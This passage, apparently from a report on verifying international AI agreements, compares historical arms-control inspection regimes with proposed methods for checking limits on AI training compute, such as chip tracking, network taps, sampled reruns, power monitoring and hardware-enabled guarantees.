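The Congressional Research Service concedes that a determined Soviet effort could still have produced and hidden extra missiles. But using them would have been risky, because an inspector with a list of serial numbers might have spotted a hidden missile when it was brought to a declared base for maintenance or deployment.

START I ran for its full 15 years. The United States and Russia settled their disputes through diplomacy and a joint commission, according to Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. Inspectors also learned a good deal about the other side's weapons and procedures beyond what related directly to the treaty's limits. By the end, the United States was far less uncertain about how many mobile missiles Russia had, so the successor treaty, New START, needed fewer inspections. Russia halted those inspections in 2022.

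### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil were regional rivals, and in the 1980s both enriched uranium in plants closed to international inspectors. In July 1991 they agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and set up a joint inspectorate, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC).

Argentina and Brazil share control of their joint nuclear inspection agency equally. Each appoints two of the four members of the governing commission and supplies six of the 12 members of the secretariat. The posts of secretary and deputy secretary alternate between them every year. The inspectors work in the two countries' nuclear industries, so they know how such plants operate, and the agency calls them in for particular missions rather than keeping them on permanent staff. Each country's inspectors visit only the other's sites, so every inspector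 represents the country with the most to lose from a breach there.

During 2024 the inspectors carried out 112 inspections, 17 of them unannounced, and 61 visits to check the design of facilities, according to ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025). The work took 543 inspector-days, 387 of them in Brazil, where transferring spent fuel at one power station required inspectors to be present almost continuously between April and September. The agency found no evidence that either country had broken its commitments. In 2025 ABACC carried out 119 inspections and supervised 75 facilities.

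Two neighbours that inspect only each other could agree to overlook breaches, and other countries would have no way of knowing. Argentina and Brazil addressed this concern in December 1991 by signing a further agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, whose staff now inspect jointly with ABACC. Other governments would have similar reason to doubt an AI agreement that only the United States and China could check.

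The assessment of ABACC's record comes from the agency itself, and Argentina and Brazil were already reconciling when they created it. Their presidents had toured each other's enrichment plants in 1987 and 1988. The inspections may have preserved trust, but some trust existed before they began.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, prohibits the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no inspectorate. Members share information voluntarily and consult one another about suspected violations.

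The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that also produced medicines and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. American officials suspected a weapons accident, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Other members had no right to inspect the site. They could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

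Defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme after the government had been violating the Biological Weapons Convention for well over a decade. Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, fled to Britain in 1989, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the breach in 1992. Wasil and colleagues attribute the convention's failure to a lack of verification and too much reliance on self-reporting.

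Biological weapons are also unusually hard to inspect, because their makers use much the same equipment as vaccine manufacturers and the agents are microscopic. The managers of a Biopreparat plant might have had an innocent explanation for everything an inspector saw. In the 1990s members of the Biological Weapons Convention studied ways to verify compliance, but the United States rejected the resulting proposal, partly because inspections might have exposed companies' proprietary information.

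### Why rivals refuse inspectors

The American objection is an example of what Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. Inspections that reveal enough to expose cheating may also reveal what an attacker needs to know. For instance, a visit to confirm that a base has no banned missiles may show how to bomb it.

Game-theoretic models such as Gan's set a minimum for q, the probability that inspectors catch a breach in time. Coe and Vaynman's model also sets a maximum. In it, one state can arm in secret, and the other can respond by attacking or arming itself. Giving inspectors more access raises q but may also improve the inspecting state's prospects in a conflict. Beyond a certain level of access, the inspecting state would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the agreement. An agreement that relies on inspections is possible only if the minimum q that deters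 cheating is no higher than the maximum q that is safe for the inspected state.

Suppose peace is worth 10 to the two states together, and the inspected state could get 4 by expelling the inspectors and arming. It will stay in the agreement only if its share is at least 4, which leaves at most 6 for the inspecting state. If the access inspectors need to deter cheating makes an attack worth 5.5 to the inspecting state, both states can still do better by keeping the peace. If that access makes an attack worth 7, no division of the 10 gives both enough to keep the peace.

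In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, an agreement would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat and however slow the response. With perfect monitoring, the inspecting state would learn of a breach at once, and its military position would be no worse than if it had never signed. Both sides would meanwhile save the cost of arming. Gan reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about short response windows because monitoring is expensive for the governments in Gan's model, whereas Coe and Vaynman assume that an inspectorate costs very little compared with an arms race or a war.

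Iraq shows how the risk of espionage can ruin an inspection regime. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct UN inspectors. Most of the obstruction concerned Saddam's palaces and the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. The United States was supporting efforts to overthrow Saddam at the time, and the CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had something to hide, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

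Between the world wars, British admirals similarly warned that inspections would reveal dangerously low stocks of war material, which could have led France to doubt Britain's promise to defend it. The great powers never agreed to limit armies or air forces, but they did limit large warships for more than a decade, because spies and newspapers could follow a battleship's construction and no inspectors had to enter a dockyard.

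Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they examined account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That figure shows how important their cases are, but it doesn't measure how much of the spending better inspections could have prevented. The National Institute for Public Policy explains the failures more simply, arguing that hostile governments do not want to limit weapons they consider essential to their goals.

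Political change at home may also matter. According to the publisher's summary on the New Books Network, Vaynman argues in a 2026 book, *Enemies in Agreement*, that the uncertainty created by a new leader or social unrest can make arms control possible. The INF talks fit both this account and the earlier one. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, between the two rounds, and the Soviet leadership then concluded that its generals opposed inspections mainly to conceal waste and incompetence. The Soviets came to see inspections as safer partly because different people were judging the danger.

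Coe and Vaynman suggest that a trusted third party could ease the problem by telling each side only whether the other was complying. The infiltration in Iraq shows how easily that trust can fail. Better satellites and other sensors help by reducing the need for inspectors. Agreements should also be easier between open societies, which have fewer secrets for an inspector to find by accident, but the United States and China are not both open societies.

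### Two properties of a technology

Vaynman and Volpe argue that two properties of a technology explain why inspections are much harder to arrange for some weapons than for others. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an observer can tell military uses of the technology from civilian ones. It depends on the physical object, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. The second, integration, is how widely the technology has spread through the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors must look more closely when distinguishability is low, and a close look reveals more unrelated secrets when integration is high.

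They applied this scheme to 24 technologies, some of which changed category over time, giving 29 cases.

| | Few specialised uses | Woven into many activities |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | 2 cases, including intercontinental missiles after 1970. Agreements face few obstacles. | 16 cases, including warships, aircraft and artillery. Many agreements, checked by spying or restricted inspections. |
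| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 cases, including nuclear materials and chemical weapons. Some agreements, often with intrusive inspections. | 5 cases: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. Almost no agreements. |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last group the "dead zone". Its only agreement is the Biological Weapons Convention, which they regard as flawed because nobody could verify compliance. Space technology moved into the dead zone during the 1970s because the same spacecraft could repair a satellite or sabotage it, and satellites were becoming essential to armed forces and businesses. Three American-Soviet attempts to ban anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban would be impossible to verify and that inspections could expose sensitive information.

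Civilian and military uses of nuclear material are also hard to tell apart, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But nuclear plants are separate from the rest of the economy, and an inspector inside one learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. That helps explain why so many governments have accepted IAEA inspectors.

In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze on long-range missiles, partly because Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in underground silos and the space rockets had become much larger, and the two countries agreed on limits without inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute the agreement to better satellites, whereas Vaynman and Volpe attribute it to the growing difference between the missiles and the space rockets. If satellites were the reason,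 better sensors might also make AI agreements possible without inspections, but if the difference between the rockets was, governments might have to change how they build and run data centres.

The pattern in the table is less conclusive than it looks. Vaynman and Volpe classified the technologies themselves, knowing how the negotiations had turned out. In their classification, missiles and space technology change category close to the years when the negotiations began to succeed or fail. The claim that matters most for AI also rests on only five cases.

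### Where AI belongs

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone. A military AI system and a civilian one may differ only in their code, so inspectors would need access to the inner workings of both. Because AI is also spreading through armed forces and industries, that access could expose much unrelated information. For these reasons, Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to limit military AI to fail, even if rivals agree that limits would benefit them all. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* likewise warns that compliance is difficult to verify in AI and that defection costs little.

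Vaynman and Volpe suggest instead restricting how states use a technology, since others can observe the effects. The 1925 Geneva Protocol, for example, banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their possession. However, other states can respond to a breach only after the damage is done. That may be tolerable for a banned type of cyberattack, but it would be too late if the breach had already produced a decisive lead.

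Inspection looks more promising for AI if inspectors don't have to separate military AI from civilian AI. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues avoids that problem by limiting the scale of training, whoever does it and for whatever purpose. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the years between the world wars, when the great powers could have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles. Such a ban would have been easy to check but ruinous for their economies. A halt to large-scale training would do less damage, since it leaves existing AI systems in use, but people would lose the benefits of better ones.

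Large data centres also share some of the features that made warships and enrichment plants easy to monitor. They are big, use a lot of electricity and take months or years to build. Coe and Vaynman argue that a ban on producing nuclear material is easier to verify than a ban on turning it into weapons, because production requires a few large plants while weapons work could take place at many military bases. By the same reasoning, the computing behind frontier AI should be easier to monitor than the many uses of the finished models.

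A satellite can only show where a data centre is. An American official similarly said in 1967 that governments could often locate nuclear plants from outside but usually needed inspectors to learn what went on inside. A data centre can train a forbidden model on the same chips that ran a permitted one the day before, so inspectors would have to go in. Unlike a nuclear plant, a large data centre may hold the secrets of thousands of companies and several government departments.

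A limit on training therefore puts AI between nuclear materials and the dead zone. It would be closer to nuclear materials if inspectors could measure a training run without seeing anything else on the chips, as the sensor at Votkinsk identified banned missiles without exposing the others. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) think verification could allow the two countries to cooperate in more ways, though they say the available methods vary in maturity and need further testing. There will also be less reason for optimism as better algorithms reduce the number of chips a covert project needs.

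### What the successes had in common

Inspectors under INF, START I and ABACC had narrow questions with clear answers: whether a missile was of a banned type, whether its serial number was on the list, or whether a plant's uranium matched its accounts. They could also check what they saw against detailed declarations. The Biological Weapons Convention offered neither advantage, and its members would have struggled to write an equally clear question for an inspector at a vaccine factory.

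The successful agreements also kept inspectors away from most other secrets. Negotiators did this at Votkinsk with a sensor and a limit on access. Argentina and Brazil could do it largely because their nuclear plants were isolated. The Iran nuclear deal opened civilian nuclear sites to close monitoring but left military bases largely alone. Iraq could not separate its weapons sites from its leader's personal security, and inspections there failed even though it no longer had the weapons.

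Another difference is how much a small breach could achieve. Under START I, a few hidden missiles would have added little to an arsenal of 6,000 warheads, so inspectors did not need to find every one. Coe and Vaynman argue more generally that a limit of one hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because the first few weapons change the balance of power most. An AI agreement would resemble the limit of zero if one covert project could produce a decisive lead, and would be more like START I if a lead took years to matter.

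These conditions usually occurred together, and there are too few cases to show which of them was essential. The record is also biased, because governments mainly sign agreements they already expect to keep. In 2002 the US Defense Secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, defended a new nuclear treaty with Russia that contained no verification measures. He told senators that neither side had an interest in evading it, since it put into writing reductions that both had already announced. Compliance with such a treaty would be almost no evidence of what keeps rivals honest. The same doubt applies, less strongly, to Argentina and Brazil.

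Some of the bias is in the opposite direction, because governments demand the strictest inspections when they trust each other least. American negotiators designed the INF and START rules around detailed scenarios of Soviet cheating, so those treaties were a harder test than Rumsfeld's. Undetected breaches also distort the record, and without the defectors, the Biological Weapons Convention might still look like a modest success.

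Iraq is a closer parallel than the INF Treaty to an AI agreement with a government that believes AI could give it a decisive lead. Neither superpower expected the missiles it gave up under the treaty to win it lasting dominance, but both Saddam Hussein and American officials thought nuclear weapons would transform Iraq's position. No level of inspection satisfied both Iraq and the United States.

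## How AI development could be jointly verified

Suppose a government declares that one of its data centres, which holds 50,000 AI chips, spent the past year running existing models and trained nothing above the agreed limit, and its rival wants proof. Inspectors settled equally narrow questions under the INF Treaty, but they could not settle this one by looking at the chips, because a chip looks the same whatever it is computing. The records that would settle it contain companies' models and customers' private conversations.

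The European Union, the United States and China already have schemes under which AI developers report on their own systems. According to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), such reports do not replace outside checks. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide those checks into smaller tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that the declared work took place as described and obeyed the rules, that the data centre did no other work, and that nobody is running a data centre they don't know about.

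Passing all these checks would not show that the limit is a good one. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use limits on training compute as a stand-in for limits on dangerous capability, because they think researchers understand AI safety too poorly to write a more direct rule.

### Counting chips and inspecting the site

Inspectors would start by counting AI chips. The *Summary* of a paper by Scher and Thiergart, published by their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes inspectors who visit a site, examine the chips for tampering and leave cameras behind. It recommends tracking chips rather than buildings, since many data centres train no AI and only a few companies can make the chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and three companies make the fast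 memory that AI chips need. *How to Catch a GPU* proposes following each new chip from the factory through testing and packaging to its place in a monitored building.

Chips could also report their own location. A chip answers signals from several servers, and the delay in each answer limits how far the chip can be from that server. But a well-resourced government might extract the secret key that identifies a chip and use it to fake the answers. Current chips are not built to withstand that kind of attack, so MIRI treats visits as the method available now.

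Inspectors can use theVchip count to calculate how much work the site could have done. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, roughly what an H100 manages in training, 50,000 chips can perform about 6 × 10^26 operations in a year, enough for about 600 training runs at the halt agreement's limit of 10^24. Inspectors therefore need to account for nearly all of the site's work, since a small unexplained fraction could hide the training of a forbidden model.

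Restricting what a site can do makes it easier to verify. Large training runs spread one calculation across many chips that must keep exchanging results, so limiting the speed of the connections between groups of chips would slow such runs. If doubts remain, the operator can switch chips off while inspectors check that they stay off. *How to Catch a GPU* treats a complete shutdown as the last resort for controlling known sites, though everyone then loses the use of the chips.

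### Recording the work

To check work after it has happened, inspectors need a record that the operator cannot rewrite. A network tap, which copies the data passing through a cable, can provide one. The tap turns each piece of data into a hash, a short string of characters. Changing the data even slightly changes the hash, and nobody can reconstruct the data from the hash alone. The rival receives only the hashes and the times at which the tap made them, while the operator keeps the data. If the rival later asks about a particular moment, the operator has to produce data that match the hash.

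*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft that invites criticism from security experts, summarises the method as "capture everything, challenge and audit random samples after". *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) would put the taps where the data centre connects to the outside world. An operator could still train a model inside the building, but to use it elsewhere, someone would have to send it through a monitored cable or carry it past guards on a storage device. If people outside used the model remotely, its answers would appear in the record and the operator would have to explain them.

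Taps at a data centre's boundary are cheap because relatively little data passes through it. Cankaya (2026), in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, puts their upfront cost at less than 0.01% of the data centre's cost. Taps on the connections between chips would reveal more, but those connections carry far more data, and Cankaya expects operators would have to install such taps in stages.

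### Rechecking a random sample

Rerunning a whole year of a data centre's work would take a second data centre of the same size, but rerunning a random sample takes very little computing power. The operator divides its records into segments, such as a batch of questions and a named model's answers. After the rival receives the hashes, it picks segments at random, and a trusted machine reruns them. If the operator invented the records to hide that it was training a new model, the rerun will not produce the recorded answers.

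If a fraction f of the segments is false and inspectors recheck n of them, the probability of finding at least one false segment is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 1% of segments are false (f = 1%) and 300 are rechecked (n = 300), the chance P of finding at least one false segment is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. Rechecking 300 segments works about as well for a site with 100 million segments as for one with 100,000, so the method suits very large data centres. For a 95% chance of detection, n has to be about 3/f, so if only 0.1% of segments are false, about 3,000 checks are needed.

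One per cent is too coarse for the data centre with 50,000 chips, because one per cent of its yearly work is about 6 × 10^24 operations, six times the halt agreement's limit. A run at the limit would use about 0.16% of the site's yearly capacity, so inspectors would need about 1,900 checks to have a 95% chance of finding it. If the year's records were divided into a million equal segments, inspectors would repeat about 0.2% of the work.

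Sampling is powerful because inspectors need to find only one false segment to expose a breach. Deterrence needs even fewer checks. In Gan's main example, a 32% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating, and 39 checks provide it if 1% of the segments are false. However, the checks have to take place within the response window. A year-end audit might find a breach that began in January, 11 months after the rival needed to know.

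### What the sample misses

Repeating a calculation does not always give exactly the same result, even when the operator is honest. Chips that work in parallel can add the same numbers in a different order, which slightly changes the rounding errors. *OVIG* (2026), which presents a method for checking training, describes exact repetition as difficult in systems tuned for speed. The method allows small differences, up to a limit set by experiment. A higher limit produces fewer false alarms but makes cheating harder to detect.

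Even rare errors can cause regular false alarms. If one honest segment in 10,000 failed to match, an audit of 300 segments would raise a false alarm about 3% of the time, and daily audits would raise about 11 a year at every site. The agreement will not last long if the rival treats each one as a breach, but if the rival learns to ignore them, a cheater can blame a faulty chip. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* therefore calls for testing to identify the usual errors in advance, and for an agreed procedure for disclosing more and more information until both sides know whether an alarm came from a fault or from cheating.

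Successfully repeating a calculation also proves only that it happened as recorded. An operator might describe forbidden training as something else and supply genuine records of it. Baker and colleagues list testing for code and data designed to fool such checks as an unsolved research problem.

Sampling the records cannot reveal work that was never recorded. Inspectors can look for such work by estimating the chips' total work from physical measurements, such as power use, and comparing it with the declared work. Training has a recognisable rhythm because all the chips work through each step together before starting the next. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that tracks this rhythm in the power supply of a whole facility. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator did not try to hide,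 with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways of disguising the training. Only one defeated the method, and at its strongest it hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the meter still detected at least 87% of the disguised runs, with false alarms in 0.1% of cases. In small-scale tests, a disguised run also needed roughly two to four times as much compute to produce an equally good model, which would be a burden for an operator with limited unexplained capacity.

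These detection rates are far above the 32% in Gan's example, but they come from simulated data centres. Measurements on real equipment have been much smaller in scale. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) used data from a single type of Nvidia chip, the H200, fitted with current sensors. A real facility also has cooling systems and many unrelated customers, and its operator could try disguises that nobody has tested.

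### Finding undeclared sites

Inspectors can use taps and meters only at sites they know about. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The main clue is the cooling equipment. Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings, so there are many more buildings to search.

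The research group Epoch AI has used satellite images, building permits and company documents to locate facilities holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. That is a low share, but the group looked only for the largest sites and used only public sources. A government could add intercepted communications, informants and chip makers' sales records.

People who work on a covert project may also reveal it. Baker and colleagues recommend protected channels for whistleblowers and interviews with staff, along with ordinary intelligence work. These methods require no new technology, and their effectiveness depends on how many people know about the project and how loyal they are. If each of 200 participants independently had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the probability that at least one would do so would be about 87%. With 50 participants, it would be about 40%.

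Such figures could be much too optimistic, as the long-hidden Soviet biological weapons programme suggests. Participants who share a fear of punishment or a belief in the project do not decide independently whether to inform. A government that can intimidate one potential informant can probably intimidate the others.

*How to Catch a GPU* concludes that the search for hidden sites will fail before the other parts of verification do. If a dangerous model takes less compute each year, inspectors have to find ever smaller sites. Monitoring a known data centre or following a new chip from the factory does not become impossible in the same way. Yet Koopmanschap and Barten, who wrote the study, compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that the proposals focus more on monitoring known sites than on finding hidden ones.

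Researchers have begun to study that gap. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on research, and one of its four groups of methods is for finding covert projects.

### What a covert project could do with the missing chips

Plan A relies on inspectors finding 98.5% of existing chips. Scott Alexander's reasoning, on Astral Codex Ten, is that most AI chips are in data centres that use as much power as a city, and that inspectors could trace most of the others through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

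Public information supports a lower figure. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China without naming an owner, and 3.36 million to a mixture of small companies and unknown buyers. Governments that can demand sellers' records should be able to trace more. But inspectors can know who owns a chip without knowing which building it is in.

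Smuggling shows how unreliable sales records can be. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought chips with the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China, in breach of American export controls. The central estimate is 660,000, about a third of all the compute in China. Indictments and press investigations account for fewer than 300,000, so more than half of the estimated total left no public trace. Many of these chips may now be running openly in Chinese data centres, where inspectors could count them, but American sales records would not have led inspectors to them.

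The number of chips that could stay hidden depends on whether the 98.5% refers to the world's chips or China's, and Alexander applies it to both. If the missing 1.5% is a share of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips, it comes to about 300,000. If it is a share of China's compute, which Epoch AI's figures put at about 2 million H100-equivalents, it comes to about 30,000. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, gives a median estimate that a competent Chinese covert project could divert 0.5% of the world's compute, or about 100,000 frontier chips.

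Any of these projects could easily break the halt agreement. If the chips performed like H100s, 30,000 of them would reach the limit of 10^24 operations in about a day, and 100,000 would take seven hours. But a model just above the limit would not be a breakout, since DeepSeek-R1 was four times above it in January 2025 and gave China no lasting advantage. To overtake everyone else, a covert project would have to do years of research and many large training runs with a very small share of the world's chips. Alexander can therefore accept that the chips exist and still expect a decisive advantage to take more than a decade.

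Plan A's co-author is less optimistic about the overall risk, estimating about a 20% chance that a covert project overtakes the deal or comes close enough to force the other parties to act. Both estimates can be right, because a typical project may need more than ten years, while a luckier or larger one, or one that finds a much better algorithm, needs far fewer. The co-author thinks the deal is more likely to fail for other reasons, with a 50% chance that it breaks down or seriously degrades within its first decade.

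The co-author also estimates how much Plan A's openness would help covert projects. If all training methods were public, 38% of overall AI progress would leak to them in usable form. The figure would be 24% if only selected auditors saw the methods, and 7% under strict secrecy. But secrecy would also keep safety information from outside researchers and the public.

Scattering hidden chips among many small sites would make them harder to find but also harder to use. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful training run spread over separate locations reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model. Inspectors should not count on that gap lasting, and in *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will learn to train large models across many sites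 with little loss of efficiency.

Building more data centres also makes inspection harder. To keep a covert project below 100,000 chips, inspectors have to account for 99.5% of a world stock of 20 million chips, and 99.95% if the stock grows to 200 million. Tracking each new chip from the factory could achieve that, but only if tracking starts before the expansion does.

### Equipment that both sides can trust

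Taps, meters and the machines that repeat calculations are useless if one government can secretly control them. The operator fears that a device made by its rival will steal its models, while the rival fears that a device made by the operator will send false reports. Each side therefore distrusts the other's devices, and most of today's best AI chips are American designs.

The two governments could design the equipment together and publish the plans. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports a recommendation to build security processors from open designs that anyone can examine, such as OpenTitan. Engineers on both sides could then look for hidden weaknesses before production starts. However, the device in a data centre may still differ from the published design, because someone may have altered it in the factory or during delivery.

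Random selection reduces this danger. Suppose a factory makes 1,000 taps, and each government may take some apart before workers install the rest. If someone has tampered with 5% of them, opening 60 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered tap. As with the work segments, the method is much less likely to catch a single altered tap. Opening a tap may also not reveal tampering, because the circuits are microscopic. Baker and colleagues list comparing a scanned chip with its published design as an unsolved engineering problem.

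*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a system for two governments that will never trust processors made by the other, even after inspecting them. Each side supplies its own processors, and both sets receive the same data and must produce the same hash. If one side tampers with its processor, the hashes will differ. Both governments need to trust only simple parts, such as cables and optical splitters, that a technician can examine directly. Guards and physical barriers keep the rival's processor from sending out anything except the agreed results.

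Rechecking samples raises the same problem on a larger scale, because the machine that repeats a calculation needs access to the model and the data. Harack and colleagues propose a mutually verified data centre, which neither side would control alone. Both governments would check its equipment and software, and it might be located on neutral ground. The operator would send the selected records there, the facility would run a program both sides had approved, and the rival would learn only whether the records complied with the rule.

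Computer scientists call this privacy-preserving computation. An article on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, describes how one party runs agreed code on its private data and the other can verify the result without seeing the data. Like the sensor at Votkinsk, this method limits what an inspection reveals. But the agreed program could still reveal too much if the rival were allowed to ask many different questions.

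Harack and colleagues also propose installing narrow-purpose monitoring devices in ordinary data centres, since the shared facility can check only the records that reach it. They designed the scheme for difficult conditions, including rapid progress in algorithms and the use of AI by armies and intelligence agencies. If military computing must also be open to checking, the shared facility would hold material that governments have never shown a rival. Their case that the scheme could work technically is stronger than the evidence that any government would agree to it.

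### Hardware that reports and hardware that prevents

Monitoring equipment could also stop a breach rather than report it. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG) combines an AI chip with a second processor, called a guarantee processor, inside a tamper-resistant case. All data entering or leaving the chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can count operations, record which data a training run used and show that certain operations did not take place. If someone opens the case, the device erases its secret keys or permanently disables itself. The device is called "flexible" because authorised parties can send it new rules.

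Depending on its rules, a flexHEG would either report a forbidden training run while letting it proceed, or block it. Simpler devices can also prevent a breach. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a circuit that lets a chip work only while it holds a valid digital licence. Checking the licence takes about 40,000 transistors, a tiny addition to a chip that has tens of billions.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers both kinds of agreement. It uses game theory to argue that an agreement covering all relevant chips could be stable, given certain assumptions about what states want and how much they fear catastrophe.

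The argument for hardware that prevents prohibited training, rather than only reporting it, is that a report may not stop the cheating. The cheating government can keep training until its rival responds, and the rival may decide that restarting a race is too dangerous. If the hardware blocks the training, the cheater must first break into thousands of devices without triggering their defences. That delays the breach, reduces what the cheater can gain and makes the outcome less dependent on a decision taken in a crisis. Prevention also protects against open withdrawal, because a government that leaves the agreement still has to unlock its chips, whereas under a reporting agreement it could use them all the same day.

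Prevention has a serious weakness if some chips escape it. Suppose one government runs a covert project on unrestricted chips and its rival discovers it. The rival can't restart its own programme because its chips are locked, so complying has left it worse off and made its threat to resume the race less credible. A secret flaw in the locking device would be worse still, since the government that found it could unlock all its chips while its rival's stayed restricted.

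Governments would also argue over who may change the rules. Whoever can send new instructions to a flexHEG might be able to disable another country's AI systems, so the device resembles a shutdown switch held by a rival. Baker and colleagues urge caution with any verification device that can also enforce rules, and suggest that several parties should have to approve each enforcement action. Requiring joint approval would prevent one government from abusing the device, but it could also let one government block a justified response.

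Prevention seems more stable than reporting when nearly every capable chip has the hardware and a breach could succeed within days. Reporting is safer while many older chips remain outside the system, because a government that discovers cheating can still use its own computers to respond. If an agreement started soon, many older chips would remain outside the system for years.

### What is ready in late 2026

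Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that nobody could yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible. States already look able to verify that a shared AI project is using its pooled resources as promised, but detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons look difficult to verify even after five years of such effort. Alexander expects the monitoring technology in Plan A to take only one to two years.

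| Method | State of development | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Visits, chip counts and cameras | Usable almost at once | Governments must grant access |
| Switching chips off and checking that they stay off | Technically possible now | Nobody can use the chips |
| Whistleblower schemes, interviews and intelligence | Usable with little preparation | Unknown chance of success |
| Taps at the edge of a data centre | Pilot stage, probably cheap | Few tests against determined attackers |
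| Rerunning random samples | Pilot stage | Small numerical differences and disguised work |
| Power measurements | Simulations and small tests | No proof at full scale |
| Security features in AI chips | Some versions are common | Too weak against a hostile government |
| FlexHEGs | Published designs | Strongest versions need new hardware |
| Mutually verified data centre | Proposal | Both sides must build and trust it |
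| Cryptographic proofs that reveal no data | Research stage | Not yet practical for large-scale checks |

Scher and Thiergart propose using people where verification technology is still immature. Inspectors and cameras can guard chips that don't yet have tamper protection, and inspectors can count chips that can't yet report their location. Governments could begin with these methods and replace them as better devices became available. An agreement would then expose the most secrets in its early years, when the parties trusted each other least.

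Baker and colleagues aim for six largely independent layers of verification, so that the system still works if one fails. One layer is inside the chips, two use separate devices (network taps and physical sensors), and three depend on people (whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence). If each layer had a 30% chance of catching a breach and they failed independently, at least one would catch it 88% of the time. In practice some would fail together. For example, a government with a small, loyal staff would weaken all three layers that depend on people.

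Baker and colleagues drew on 18 interviews with experts and found a plausible solution to every technical problem they identified. But they thought that a determined government could evade the technical layers until engineers made substantial progress, and that many of the devices still had to be built or tested against attacks.

Companies are already testing some verification methods. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a 2026 article by the hardware company Amodo Design, describes a pilot that combines network taps with repeated calculations on one rack of H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, operates a test site with H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring. The team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes, so its results should be more informative than a developer's own demonstration.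 Both tests are tiny compared with a data centre with 50,000 chips.

Equipment that satisfies American engineers may still be unacceptable in China. The paper by Shih and colleagues, published on 24 November 2026, is useful partly because researchers from both countries wrote it. They recommend turning broad goals into specific, checkable claims, and they group verification methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Inspectors and interviews would count as oversight, repeated calculations and cryptographic proofs as proof, and taps, meters and secure chips as infrastructure. They regard the three as complementary, so governments could start with oversight while engineers improved the other two.

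Shih and colleagues also discuss how the two countries could do research on verification that both would trust. Amodo Design cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 as a precedent. In that experiment, American and Soviet scientists tried out their instruments by measuring nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The two governments ratified their treaties limiting such explosions two years later.

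## Commitments that depend on the other side's conduct

If an audit reveals a forbidden training run, the simplest response for the government that kept the agreement is to stop keeping its own side. Under specific reciprocity, each party owes its duty only while the other performs a matching one. Each government carries out the penalty itself, so no court or outside enforcer has to act.

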